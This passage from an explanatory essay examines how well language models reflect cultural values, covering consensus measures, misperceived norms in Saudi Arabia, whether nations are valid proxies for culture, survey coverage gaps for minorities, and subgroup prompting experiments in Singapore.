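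The models agreed more than people did in ten of the 12 subjects in the multi-culture countries and in eight of the 12 in the single-culture countries. In both groups, the models agreed less than people did on ethical values, the subject that sounds closest to norms, and their key matched on half the questions or fewer.

Pothugunta and Lalor's significance tests compare the two groups of countries, not models with people. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance of at least one false positive, so they corrected for the number of tests. After correction, one difference remained significant: the models' shortfall in agreement on happiness and well-being was larger in single-culture countries (corrected p = 0.036). Politics and security came close to significance, at 0.093 each. No difference in consensus consistency remained significant. The corrected tests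 therefore don't support the three kinds of result, which only describe averages over five countries.

Even the remaining difference may have little to do with culture. The happiness questions cover how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, shelter or cash, or felt unsafe at home, in the past year. If most Germans and Japanese answer "never", they agree because they are well off, and Germany and Japan are much richer than Peru or Colombia. Romney and colleagues designed their model for shared knowledge and warned that data on personal preferences need a different one. Many World Values Survey questions are about such preferences, while the happiness questions are about facts of a household's life.

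The line between consensus inflation and a heterogeneity gap also depends partly on the answer scale. The corruption questions have four options and the science questions have ten, so the same rounding rule requires a much closer match on the science questions.

Consensus inflation could also arise without the models misjudging anyone, because most of the prompts asked how someone from the country would answer. Ten models that knew the country perfectly might all give its most common answer, like the panel simulated from best guesses. The 60 sets of answers also aren't independent, because each model produced six of them and several models belong to the same family. If the models all picked up the same error from similar training text, the theory would count it as shared knowledge. The wording of the prompts can't explain the poor matches on economics and science, so those are better evidence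 that the models misjudge people.

Another weakness is that the competence score ignores whether a person's position on the first pattern is positive or negative. In a town whose two camps had opposite rules on everything, all four residents would get the same high score, and the first pattern would explain 73% of their agreement, just as in the town with one culture. Real populations are rarely so opposed, but a method for studying divided countries should distinguish these two towns.

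*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* used the test on simulated people. For each of 20 countries, a model played a panel of four personas who judged 310 moral dilemmas. Every panel passed, with a median ratio above 22 for both models tested. This rules out four unrelated caricatures, but a panel whose members are too alike would pass even more easily. The study therefore also counted how often the four personas disagreed, which was on only about one in ten dilemmas on average.

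### When people misjudge one another

Private opinion and shared expectation usually match, but *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a case in Saudi Arabia where they differed. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and surveyed them anonymously in groups of 30 from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the other 29. In the survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then had an incentive to guess correctly how many others in the room had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low. In a national online sample of about 1,500, 82% agreed, and 92% underestimated how many others did.

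The men might have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. To check, the researchers showed some online respondents a list of policy positions and asked only how many they supported. Some lists included women working and others didn't, so the researchers could estimate support for it from the difference in average counts, without anyone having to admit to supporting it. By this method, support was 80%.

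Bursztyn and colleagues call the situation pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold an opinion, wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one, and so act against their own view. Similarly, most white Americans in 1968 greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. Underestimating support is not enough to meet the full definition, though. A man who guesses 70% when the truth is 87% still knows that most men agree with him.

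A user might ask a culturally aligned model whether it is acceptable in Saudi Arabia for a woman to work outside the home. Both the most common answer and the spread of opinion favour yes, at least among young married men, but only 4% of the men in the national survey had a wife who worked outside the home. A woman who wants to know how her neighbours would react needs to know what they think others expect of them, because that affects what they say and do.

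If the user asks what Saudi men think of women working, the model should report the private majority. Saying that they disapprove would repeat the mistake the men made about one another. Language models may be prone to this mistake because they learn from public text, and people who fear disapproval tend to keep quiet. If the user asks what to expect, the best reply is that most young married men support women working, and that many of them don't realise how many others do.

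Such a reply can also change the norm it describes. Bursztyn and colleagues told half the men in their Riyadh experiment the true figure for their group. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, against 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of their wives had applied for a job outside the home, against 6% of the other men's wives, although the study was too small to detect a change in employment. In a separate experiment with about 300 women looking for work, a short message quoting the 82% figure raised the share who chose a job outside the home over a similar one at home from 18% to 33%. A chatbot that gave this information would be doing what the experimenters did on a much larger scale, while one that said "most men there disapprove" could help the misunderstanding persist.

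This case is awkward for the claim that culture is what people expect of one another, because the expectation rested partly on an error that learning one number could begin to correct. A defender of the claim can reply that the norm was real while it lasted, because it affected whether women looked for work. Private opinions alone wouldn't have explained why so few wives had jobs. Still, researchers needed surveys to discover both the opinions and the misjudgements. The defenders of surveys seem right that asking people is the best method available, but a survey that asks people only for their own opinions leaves out what they believe others think, and a model needs that information too.

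The answer can also change with the wording. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that male and female students surveyed at King Saud University in Riyadh also underestimated support for women's employment, but the pattern was markedly different on questions about how women's work affects the family. A model that has learned one Saudi norm about women and work can't safely infer the others.

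### How much deviation a society tolerates

Societies also differ in how strictly they enforce their norms. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, 2011) calls a culture tight if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if it has weak norms and high tolerance. The study surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations. Six items measured tightness, including one on whether others "will strongly disapprove" when someone in the country behaves inappropriately. Respondents also rated how appropriate 12 behaviours (such as eating, arguing and kissing) were in 15 settings (such as libraries, funerals and parks). According to Discover's *Loose vs. tight societies*, Singapore, Japan and Pakistan were fairly tight, and New Zealand, the Netherlands and the United States were loose.

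The tightness items treat people as informants about their society's rules, much as consensus theory does, and the informants largely agreed. On a scale where 0 means random answers and 1 means complete agreement, average agreement within nations was 0.85. National averages were also very reliable. But only about 13% of the variation in individual ratings lay between nations, so knowing where someone lives helps fairly little in predicting how strict they find it. The samples mixed students with people from a wide range of occupations, and the respondents could have misjudged their neighbours, as the Saudi men did.

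If these differences are real, how much agreement a society expects is part of its culture, and a model that makes every country equally conformist misrepresents that culture. Exaggerating agreement on how to behave would be a bigger mistake about the Netherlands than about Japan. Pothugunta and Lalor put both countries in the single-culture group, so their averages can't show whether the models reflected this difference. The training results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on survey answers could make the difference harder to see.

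Tightness is separate from private agreement. People in a tight society may follow a rule they disagree with, while people in a loose one may all like a rule but not mind when someone breaks it. A model that matched opinion perfectly in Japan and the Netherlands could predict whether people in each country approve of eating in a library, but not how they would treat someone who ate there.

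## Whether a nation can stand for a culture

Gelfand gave each nation a single tightness score, even though people's ratings varied far more within nations than between them. Researchers do something similar whenever they compare a model with "Japan" or "Egypt". The case for using the nation as a proxy for culture has three premises:

- Nations differ in values.
- Shared schools, laws and media cause part of this difference.
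- No better way of grouping people has comparable data.

If all three are true, the nation is the best stand-in for culture that researchers have, though it could still be a poor one. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) set a stricter test in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, which requires values to be similar within countries and different between them. They conclude that countries fail this test. Much of the dispute is about how to interpret the share of variance.

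### What a share of variance means

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Part of the variance in people's answers comes from differences between national averages, and the rest comes from disagreement among people in the same country.

Suppose two countries of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 70% say yes in one and 30% in the other. Score yes as 1 and no as 0. The overall mean is 0.5 and everyone is 0.5 away from it, so the total variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The national means, 0.7 and 0.3, are each 0.2 away from the overall mean, so the variance between the countries is 0.2² = 0.04. The share between countries is:

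0.04 / 0.25 = 16%

The other 84% lies within the countries, although most people in one disagree with most people in the other. The same calculation for other splits shows how slowly the share grows:

| Say yes in each country | Share of variance between countries | Two compatriots agree | Two people from different countries agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 52% | 48% |
| 70% and 30% | 16% | 58% | 42% |
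| 80% and 20% | 36% | 68% | 32% |
| 95% and 5% | 81% | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Differences between countries would account for four fifths of the variance in answers only if the countries were almost unanimous on opposite sides. National averages can therefore differ widely even when that share is small.

Careless answers further reduce the share of variance that lies between countries. If some people tick a box too high on a ten-point scale and others too low, answers vary more within each country. These errors largely cancel out in the national averages, so the variance between countries hardly changes.

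Small shares also add up over many questions. If the 70/30 split occurs on 20 questions whose answers are unrelated within each country, people in the first country say yes to 14 on average and people in the second to six. Someone could then guess a stranger's country from whether they said yes to more or fewer than ten questions, tossing a coin for exactly ten. That guess would be right about 97% of the time, compared with 70% for a guess based on one answer.

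For a model that tries to match the spread of opinion, a 70/30 split and a 30/70 split are different targets. Large variance within countries isn't by itself a reason to stop grouping people by country, because any other grouping might leave just as much.

### How much of the variance lies between countries

The best-known evidence against national differences comes from *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011), which used three datasets with about 169,000 respondents in total: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most, and values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. They concluded that this consensus refutes strong claims that culture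 determines values.

Fischer and Schwartz tested two other possible explanations for their results and ruled out both. The first is that people judge themselves against their neighbours. Someone who is obedient by world standards might then claim to be only averagely obedient because everyone around them is too, which would hide a national difference. The second is that people differ in how they use answer scales.

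The one exception was conformity values, which concern following rules and not upsetting others. Only these looked like good candidates for measuring culture as a shared system of meaning. This suggests that a nation may be a better proxy for shared norms than for personal priorities.

Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework, covering 32 countries and regions. They looked at four of his scales: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (how far people prize success and competition over care and quality of life), and uncertainty avoidance. Only 16% to 21% of the variance in scores lay between countries. Hofstede had reported 4.2% for answers to his original survey, and a later reanalysis of his data found 1% to 7%.

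Hofstede's 4.2% describes variation among individual people, but each data point in the larger analysis is the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging removes most of the disagreement within each sample. The popular summary that 80% of cultural variation lies within countries therefore describes variation among samples, and probably understates how much individuals in a country differ.

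Taras and colleagues also argue that other groupings work better than countries. Seven broad occupations accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, far more than 32 countries did. Occupation accounted for less of the variance in masculinity than country did (12.8% against 18.5%), but they still prefer occupation because its F-statistic was higher (18.3 against 6.2). The F-statistic compares variation between groups with variation within them, adjusting for the number of groups, so it is a fair test of whether a grouping is more than noise. But a developer who can set 32 targets would still capture more of the variation in masculinity by using countries.

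Their evidence that economic freedom, corruption and unemployment mark better boundaries than country is weaker than it looks, because these are properties of countries. Sorting countries by freedom merges them into fewer groups, which can't raise the unadjusted share of variance between groups. Where freedom did better than country, the advantage must come from something else, such as changes within countries over the decades, gaps in the data, or the method's adjustment for the number of groups. The team also counted all the Arab countries as one unit, which biases the comparison against country.

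The result suggests that a separate cultural profile for every country may be unnecessary. A search for the best number of clusters found four for individualism, divided mainly by personal and national wealth, and seven or eight for the other scales. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may be closer in work values to a lawyer in Shanghai than to a construction worker a few blocks away. They limit the claim to the kind of values Hofstede measured, and accept that the country may be the best proxy for language and customs.

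Nations do differ in values on average, but the differences are modest for general priorities and vary from one value to another. Some measured differences may also be artefacts of measurement. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites Alemán and Woods, who warned that the World Values Survey's value scales may not measure the same thing in every country. The scales seemed comparable enough only among rich post-industrial democracies. Other research has found the European Social Survey's shorter set of value questions more reliable across countries.

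### Why regions cluster by nation

A different test supports using nations to represent cultures. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, asked whether the regions of a country resemble one another. According to van Pinxteren, they used World Values Survey data to cluster 299 regions in 28 countries by similarity. If national culture didn't matter, regions from different countries should have mixed freely. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 58 of the 64 regions instead clustered with the other regions of their own country.

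This result is striking because colonial powers drew many of Africa's borders. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. They also observe that the cultures on both sides of a border can be virtually identical. The clusters suggest that such cases are less typical than critics of using nations as a proxy for culture tend to assume, at least in comparisons between whole regions.

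Regions can cluster by nation even if most variance lies within countries, because regional averages cancel out individual disagreement. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say yes to a question, so only 4% of the variance lies between the countries. If a survey interviews 100 people in each region, and the regions don't really differ within a country, a regional figure will typically be about five points off. The countries are 20 points apart, so a clustering method would sort most regions correctly from this one question, and nearly all of them from a whole questionnaire. Fischer and Schwartz describe how much individuals differ, whereas Minkov and Hofstede compare regional averages.

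National teams run the survey, so an odd translation or a local interviewing habit could produce clusters like these by making all the regions of a country look alike. The test also compares only places. A region contains rich and poor people, and often several religions, so its average can't show whether religion or class would group people better than nationality does.

Regions can also be useful units for studying culture. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* analysed answers to World Values Survey questions from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions. The regions differed along a scale from individualism to collectivism that resembled the one found between nations and was linked to similar causes, such as wealth. A model that matches Russia as a whole would miss those differences.

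Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) make the strongest case for letting a nation stand for a culture. They describe national culture as having a gravitational field. As Wightman and colleagues summarise it, they see nations as powerful cultural units around which individuals organise, with a stronger effect than demographic differences within a country or religions that span the world. The metaphor allows for wide variation, since people can be far from the centre and still be pulled towards it. It also suggests that a national target could legitimately represent a centre and the spread around it, rather than beliefs that all citizens share.

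### Whether schools, laws and media are the cause

Any difference between nations could simply reflect who lives in them. A survey will get different answers in a country with many old, religious farmers than in one with many young, secular office workers, even if the countries' institutions have no influence. In that case, a researcher could group people by age, religion and occupation and ignore the country.

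One argument for letting a nation stand for a culture is that a country's institutions shape its people's values. Taras and colleagues set out this argument, although they reject the conclusion. Education systems, laws and much of the media usually stop at national borders, and for most of history travel was slow and expensive, so people under the same institutions should come to hold similar values. People with similar values may also prefer to live under one government. The two processes can reinforce each other, which makes it hard to tell how much the institutions contribute.

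Greenfield (2013) gives a reason to think that modern institutions may make nation a weaker proxy for culture than it used to be. Nearly every country now has cities, the internet and comprehensive formal schooling, which makes countries more alike, while values within each country become more varied. Greenfield thinks Fischer and Schwartz probably would not have obtained their results some decades earlier. Schools that taught a distinctive national curriculum could still make countries differ, so the effect of schooling depends on how much schools in different countries have in common.

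The anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson raised a more basic objection in a 1992 article, which challenged the idea that the world consists of separate cultures, each with its own territory. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) draws on their argument that nation states are political creations, which colonisation, migration and economic change formed and continue to alter. Treating national borders as the edges of cultures makes those borders look natural, when they are recent and contested.

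Even if nations began as political creations, they can still influence culture. A state that runs the schools for a century may make its people more alike than they were at first, and the African clusters are consistent with that. But this influence doesn't show that each nation has one culture or that a culture ends at the border, and many benchmarks that use nation as a proxy for culture need one of those stronger claims.

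### From a national average to a person

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from facts about groups. Its simplest form is treating a group's average as a description of each member. If 70% of people in a country say yes to a question, an assistant that assumes every user from there would say yes will be wrong about three in ten of them.

The fallacy can also concern how two opinions go together. Suppose two countries answer two yes-or-no questions as follows:

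| Answers | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 40% | 0% |
| Yes to the first question only | 30% | 30% |
| Yes to the second question only | 30% | 30% |
| No to both | 0% | 40% |

In the first country, 70% say yes to each question, and in the second, 30% do. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that people who say yes to one question tend to say yes to the other. Within each country, however, people who say yes to one question are less likely to say yes to the other. In the first country, everyone who says no to the first question says yes to the second, but only 57% of those who say yes to the first do. In the second country, 43% of those who say no to the first question say yes to the second, and none of those who say yes to the first do.

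*Fashion Founded on a Flaw (2013)* argues that research on national culture often commits a more extreme, causal version of the fallacy. This version treats national culture as determining what people do, leaving no room for other influences or their own choices. A model makes this mistake if it attributes a Japanese colleague's silence in a meeting to Japanese culture when the colleague may be tired.

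Hofstede replied to his critics that his scores are suitable only for comparing nations, and that researchers need matched samples to compare them. That reply works for an economist who relates national scores to trade, but it helps little with a chatbot, which talks to one person at a time. Country prompting also invites the ecological fallacy because the prompt is about one person, but a model can avoid this by stating what percentage of the country gives each answer. The fallacy is therefore a reason not to use national data to guess what a person believes, though the data can still be used to describe a country.

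### Which Europeans agree with language models

In research on model alignment, Wightman and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far between nationality and other social characteristics. They used the European Social Survey from 2023 and 2024, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. The 47 questions covered trust, climate change, European unification, income inequality, gender equality and attitudes to gay people, along with 21 questions from a values questionnaire by Shalom Schwartz.

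They asked ten models the same questions in English, 20 times each, without naming a country or describing a person. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Two of the ten were the same Mistral model with different amounts of reasoning. The team dropped questions that any model refused all 20 times. For each remaining question, it measured the distance between the model's most frequent answer and every respondent's answer. A respondent's agreement score works like the soft metric from the comparison of Egyptians and Americans, except that it divides each gap by the number of options. On a five-option question, a difference of one step lowers agreement by 0.2. Average agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models. Because the score is based on distance, it favours models that choose middle answers, as Mistral Large often did.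 The team checked how a model that always chose the midpoint would have scored, and concluded that a preference for middle answers couldn't explain the main patterns, though it could affect the results for some groups.

Agreement was highest in Scandinavia and central Europe and lowest in some Balkan and Baltic countries. The gap between Sweden, at the top, and Bulgaria, at the bottom, was wider than the gap within any single social characteristic:

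| Groups compared | Difference in agreement |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

These differences are fairly small, and even the largest is less than half a step on a five-option question. Muslims had the lowest agreement with the models of any social group, 0.035 below the average, and Eastern Orthodox Christians also scored low. Religious people agreed with the models less than non-religious people. Agreement rose with income and education, and people with doctorates scored noticeably higher than those with master's degrees. People who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below the average.

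Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and gay rights may explain the religious pattern, because most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. The group differences also overlap with national ones. Many Orthodox respondents live in Bulgaria, Greece, Serbia or Ukraine, so part of the apparent religious gap may be a national gap, or the reverse.

To separate the two, the team tested how well each predicts a person's agreement with a model. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. The 15 social characteristics together, including age, sex, education, income, occupation, religion and time spent online, did about as well as country or worse for every model. Using both explained clearly more than either alone (27.8% for DeepSeek V4 and 42.8% for Claude Opus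 4.7), but still left more than half of the variance unexplained.

For all but one model, letting the characteristics interact with one another and with country improved the predictions only slightly. Education, for instance, seems to shift agreement with the models in much the same way across Europe. The interactions would have mattered more if Swedish graduates had agreed with the models more than other Swedes did, while Bulgarian graduates agreed less than other Bulgarians did.

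The researchers then tested whether the gaps between countries came from differences in their mix of respondents. They reweighted the data to give every country the same mix, giving extra weight to people who were typical of the whole sample but unusual for their own country. The standard deviation between countries fell by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model, far less than expected if the mix of respondents explained the gaps. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

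This is good evidence that the country gaps aren't just gaps in age, income or education. It is weaker evidence about religion, because reweighting left noticeable religious differences between countries, and religion was the characteristic with the widest gap in agreement. There may be too few Orthodox Swedes or Protestant Bulgarians for any weighting to make the two populations alike. The result also doesn't show that schools, laws or media caused the remaining gaps, which could have other explanations, such as history or local customs.

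Each of Schwartz's 21 questions describes a person, for example someone who wants to be rich or who follows tradition, and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. On these questions, country explained much less of the variance for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models than it did on the full set, and also less relative to the social characteristics. Country remained far ahead of the social characteristics only for Claude Opus 4.6. The drop in the other models fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that people in different countries have similar priorities.

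Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions may mainly reflect a country's political climate and media. If so, the nation works best as a proxy for opinions about public affairs, and it would suit GlobalOpinionQA, whose questions are largely political, better than it would suit a test of deeper values.

All these percentages describe people's agreement with models, not their values, and country can explain all of the variance in one and none in the other. Suppose a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, everyone in one country answers 3, and everyone in another answers 7. Country explains all of the variance in values but none of the variance in agreement, since everyone is two points from the model's answer. If instead everyone in the first country answers 5 and the second is split evenly between 0 and 10, the national averages are identical, so country explains none of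 the variance in values but all of the variance in agreement.

In the published results, country explained almost four times as much of the variance in agreement for one model as for another, even though the respondents and their answers were the same for all ten models. The study therefore can't settle how much Europeans' values depend on nationality. It does show that developers who look only at countries, or ignore them, will miss a lot about which people a model fits badly.

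### How benchmark authors use the proxy

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for six design flaws in benchmarks that deal with culture or bias. They chose the benchmarks by hand and describe the work as qualitative, so the counts below are not estimates for the whole field. The paper's text refers to 20 benchmarks, but its published list has 21.

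| Design flaw | Entries with the flaw |
|---|---|
| Reflects the skewed user base of online platforms | 20 |
| Treats a few annotators as representatives of a group | 16 |
| Reduces moral judgement to scales or yes-or-no answers | 7 |
| Uses the nation as a proxy for culture | 6 |
| Assumes that a culture agrees | 6 |
| Removes social or historical context | 4 |

The six that use the nation as a proxy are BLEnD, CDEval, CulturalAtlas, LLM-GLOBE, SeaExam and X-FACTR. CulturalAtlas attaches norms to a country with phrases such as "In Chinese culture". SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, which hides differences between nations as well as within them. LLM-GLOBE treats the Arabic language as a sign of "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers outside that region.

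The audit's count of six may be too low, because it doesn't mark NormAd as using the nation as a proxy, even though NormAd sorts its etiquette scenarios by country and covers 75 of them. Several other entries, such as BBQ, test for stereotypes and don't need a national target. The proxy is therefore probably more common among benchmarks that try to measure a country's values than the table suggests.

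Benchmark authors tend to defend using nations as a proxy for culture on practical grounds. Durmus and colleagues called their country average a simplifying assumption, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that surveys remain attractive because they allow comparisons across many populations and models. Hofstede made the same case for his own field, writing that nations "are usually the only kind of units available for comparison". Taras and colleagues complain that many researchers now add a paragraph about the limits of national averages, or write "national culture" instead of "culture", and then carry on as before.

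The practical defence of using nations is weaker than it used to be for broad social groups. The World Values Survey and the European Social Survey record each respondent's age, education, religion and other characteristics, so researchers can compare graduates or Muslims across countries using the same questions they use to compare nations. The work on Europe does this. But income is missing for about a fifth of the European respondents, and survey designers still choose the categories, so researchers cannot identify a group whose members share a way of life that the questionnaire doesn't ask about.

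AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend treating the nation as "one layer among many", alongside local, transnational and diasporic ties, and keeping it for purposes such as regulation, where the country is the relevant unit. They also suggest studying how people use ideas such as freedom, kinship or authority in law, religion, activism and everyday talk. Such studies would reveal disagreements that a national percentage hides, but they would be slow, and their results would be hard to turn into scores for 30 countries.

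Dividing existing survey samples into smaller groups is cheaper, but the groups soon become too small for precise estimates. The European Social Survey interviewed 1,230 people in Sweden. A group that makes up 3% of the population would have about 37 people in that sample, and the margin of error on a question that divides them evenly would be about 16 percentage points.

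## Minorities, dissenters, diasporas and peoples without a state

A Swedish minority with 37 respondents at least appears in the data, even if nobody can measure its opinions precisely. Other people drop out of a national figure altogether, for different reasons:

- The majority outvotes them. A survey interviews them in the right proportion, but there are too few of them to affect the result much.
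- The survey never reaches them, because they live in an excluded region, lack citizenship or don't speak an interview language.
- A label merges them with others, as "Malaysian" does with Malays, Chinese, Indians and indigenous peoples.
- They live elsewhere. A diaspora is a population that lives outside the country its members or their ancestors came from.
- A border divides them, so one people becomes a small minority in several states.

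Dissenters, who disagree with most of their own group, can drop out too, even if they belong to the majority.

### When the majority outvotes a group

In an invented country, 90% of people belong to one ethnic group and 10% to another. On some question, 80% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one say yes. The national share is:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A model that always gives the modal answer says yes. If it instead draws at random from the national spread, it says yes 74% of the time, and its chance of agreeing with a member of the smaller group is 0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8, or about 36%:

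| Target | Agrees with larger group | Agrees with smaller group | Agrees with everyone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Random draw | 64% | 36% | 62% |

The random draw cuts the gap in agreement between the groups from 60 points to 29. The smaller group gains 16 points and the larger one loses 16, but the larger group has nine times as many members, so average agreement falls. The model's answer still differs from that of a smaller-group member almost two times in three.

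Stating the percentages avoids that problem but doesn't show who holds which view. The national figure would be 74% if 82% of the larger group and nobody in the smaller group said yes. It would also be 74% if 71% of the larger group and everyone in the smaller group said yes. The national figure therefore narrows the larger group's support to an 11-point range, but the smaller group's could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

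Most people who say "no" are dissenters within the majority, so it would also be a mistake to treat "no" as the minority's opinion. Of the 26% of the country who say "no", 18 points come from the larger group and eight from the smaller one.

Existing language models seem to fit less visible people worse. In their comparison of Egypt and the United States, AlKhamissi and colleagues predicted that models would match a working-class person in Aswan, in southern Egypt, less well than an upper-middle-class person in Cairo. They found that models matched respondents from underrepresented backgrounds less well.

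### Who the surveys leave out

A group's answers can appear in national survey figures, even as a minority view, only if the survey sampled that group. The technical reports behind these figures list many people whom the surveys left out. The examples below come from World Values Survey's *Wave 7* report on Myanmar, Arab Barometer's *Wave VII Technical Report* and Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025).

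| Country | Survey | Places left out | Interview languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | World Values Survey, 2020 | Kachin, Kayah, Chin and Rakhine states | Burmese |
| Algeria | Arab Barometer, 2022 | Nine of 48 provinces | Arabic |
| Nigeria | Pew, 2025 | Adamawa, Borno, Yobe and disputed parts of Taraba | English, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba |
| India | Pew, 2025 | Manipur, Meghalaya, Mizoram, Nagaland, Sikkim and two island territories | 12 languages |
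| Israel | Pew, 2025 | East Jerusalem and unsanctioned outposts | Arabic, Hebrew |
| Turkey | Pew, 2025 | Earthquake areas in three provinces | Turkish |

In Myanmar, the team planned to include Rakhine but replaced it late in fieldwork because of fighting between local and national armies. It left out three other states from the start, citing danger in some places and small populations in others. All four states are named after ethnic minorities, so the sample of 1,200 probably contains too many Bamar, the country's largest ethnic group. The World Values Survey left out Jeju Island in South Korea because it has less than 1% of the population.

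As with Canada's northern territories, such gaps barely affect a national percentage but leave a model with no information about the people there. The four missing states in Myanmar have 9% of its population. If 74% in the rest of the country say yes to a question, the national figure must be between 67% and 76%, whatever the missing 9% think.

Citizenship rules exclude people too. The World Values Survey's general definition covers residents of any nationality, but its fieldwork in Argentina and Serbia targeted only citizens. Arab Barometer also interviewed only citizens in Algeria. A Bolivian who has lived in Buenos Aires for 20 years without becoming an Argentine citizen is in no country's target population, because they are ineligible in Argentina as a foreigner and in Bolivia as a non-resident.

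A survey's language excludes fewer people where more of them are bilingual. Pew interviewed people in Spain only in Castilian Spanish, but nearly all speakers of Catalan, Basque and Galician also speak Castilian, so most of them could have taken part. In Turkey, people who speak only Kurdish couldn't take part in a survey in Turkish. The 92% of "Turks" who called affairs morally unacceptable were therefore residents of Turkey who could answer in Turkish.

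Researchers can fix some of these gaps by spending more. In India, Pew chose 250 villages and urban wards for its national sample, then added 100 more in subdistricts where most people are Muslim so that it could describe Indian Muslims more precisely. But Pew weights the extra answers down in the national figure, as it does in its American sample, so a developer who wants a model to reflect Muslim opinion in India has to use them separately.

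### When one label covers several peoples

Researchers who build tests of cultural knowledge can also hide a group under a broad label. Hew, Low and colleagues (2025), in *MyCulture*, complain that existing benchmarks are often "multinational in scope but monocultural at the national level". Their benchmark has 2,652 questions about arts, clothing, customs, entertainment, food and religion in Malaysia, and covers several ethnic groups in both the eastern and western parts of the country.

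Fourteen models were tested on the same content with and without answer choices. Every model scored at least 17 points lower without the choices, which suggests that multiple-choice tests overstate how much models know about Malaysian life. However, the questions are in Malay, and a single score for Malaysia could hide differences between groups. A model that knew Malay customs well and those of the Iban of Borneo badly could get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

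Labels below the level of the nation can also hide differences. According to *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), the historical suppression of Kurdish left few written texts from which a model could learn the language. Most of the available data and tools are for Central and Northern Kurdish, with very little for Southern Kurdish. A developer could truthfully advertise support for Kurdish while leaving out many of its speakers.

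### Splitting Singapore into 98 groups

Giving each group its own target might remedy both outvoting and merging. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, using the World Values Survey's 2,012 respondents in Singapore. They grouped respondents by sex, age, ethnicity or religion, and then by pairs of these characteristics, such as Malays aged 35 to 44. They kept the 98 groups that had at least 30 respondents. Each group's target was its most common answer to each of 214 questions.

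On 49 of the questions, every group had the same most common answer. The groups differed most on religious values and least on trust and membership of organisations. When asked how worried they were about a war involving Singapore, women over 35 most often said "very much", while men of every age most often said "not much". When asked whether taxing the rich to help the poor is an essential part of democracy, people over 65 most often gave the highest score, while those aged 25 to 34 most often gave a five.

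The researchers told each model to answer as a typical Singaporean with the stated characteristics. GPT-4.1, the best of the four OpenAI models they tested, correctly named the most common answer 57.4% of the time. Seven small open models averaged 45.0%.

They then trained the small models on the modal answers of 50 groups and tested them on the other 48, which combined characteristics in ways the training data didn't. Average accuracy rose to 62.4%, and the best model, Sailor2, improved from 35.6% to 72.0%. This suggests a developer wouldn't need separate training data for every combination of characteristics.

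The gains were not equal, as these averages over the small models show:

| Group | Respondents | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malays aged 35–44 | 41 | 38.1% | 56.9% |
| Malays aged 55–64 | 46 | 39.7% | 55.2% |
| Chinese aged 25–34 | 252 | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Indian Hindus | 109 | 44.3% | 66.9% |
| Chinese Protestants | 327 | 49.4% | 67.0% |

Malays aged 55 to 64 started with the second-lowest accuracy of the 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity, and gained the least. Indian Hindus gained the most of the eight groups defined by ethnicity and religion, so the gains didn't simply follow group size. Inequality between groups fell under one scoring rule and rose under another. The relative gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-matched groups narrowed from 24% to 18%, but the gap widened from 28% to about 34% when the researchers measured how far wrong answers were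 from the right ones.

The minimum of 30 respondents per group also removed some groups. Six age bands and three ethnic groups give 18 combinations, but only 13 remain. The five missing ones are all Malay or Indian, including Malays over 65 and Indians aged 16 to 24. Applying the same minimum to every group removes minorities first, because splitting a small group soon leaves too few people.

Even the groups that remain may have unreliable targets. Tan and colleagues found that the most common answers in smaller groups did not generally lead by narrower margins, and took this as a sign that small samples hadn't distorted the results. But a ten-point lead is much less certain among 36 Indian Muslims than among 517 Chinese Buddhists, so some of the models' apparent errors about small groups could come from incorrect targets.

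### One people on two sides of a border

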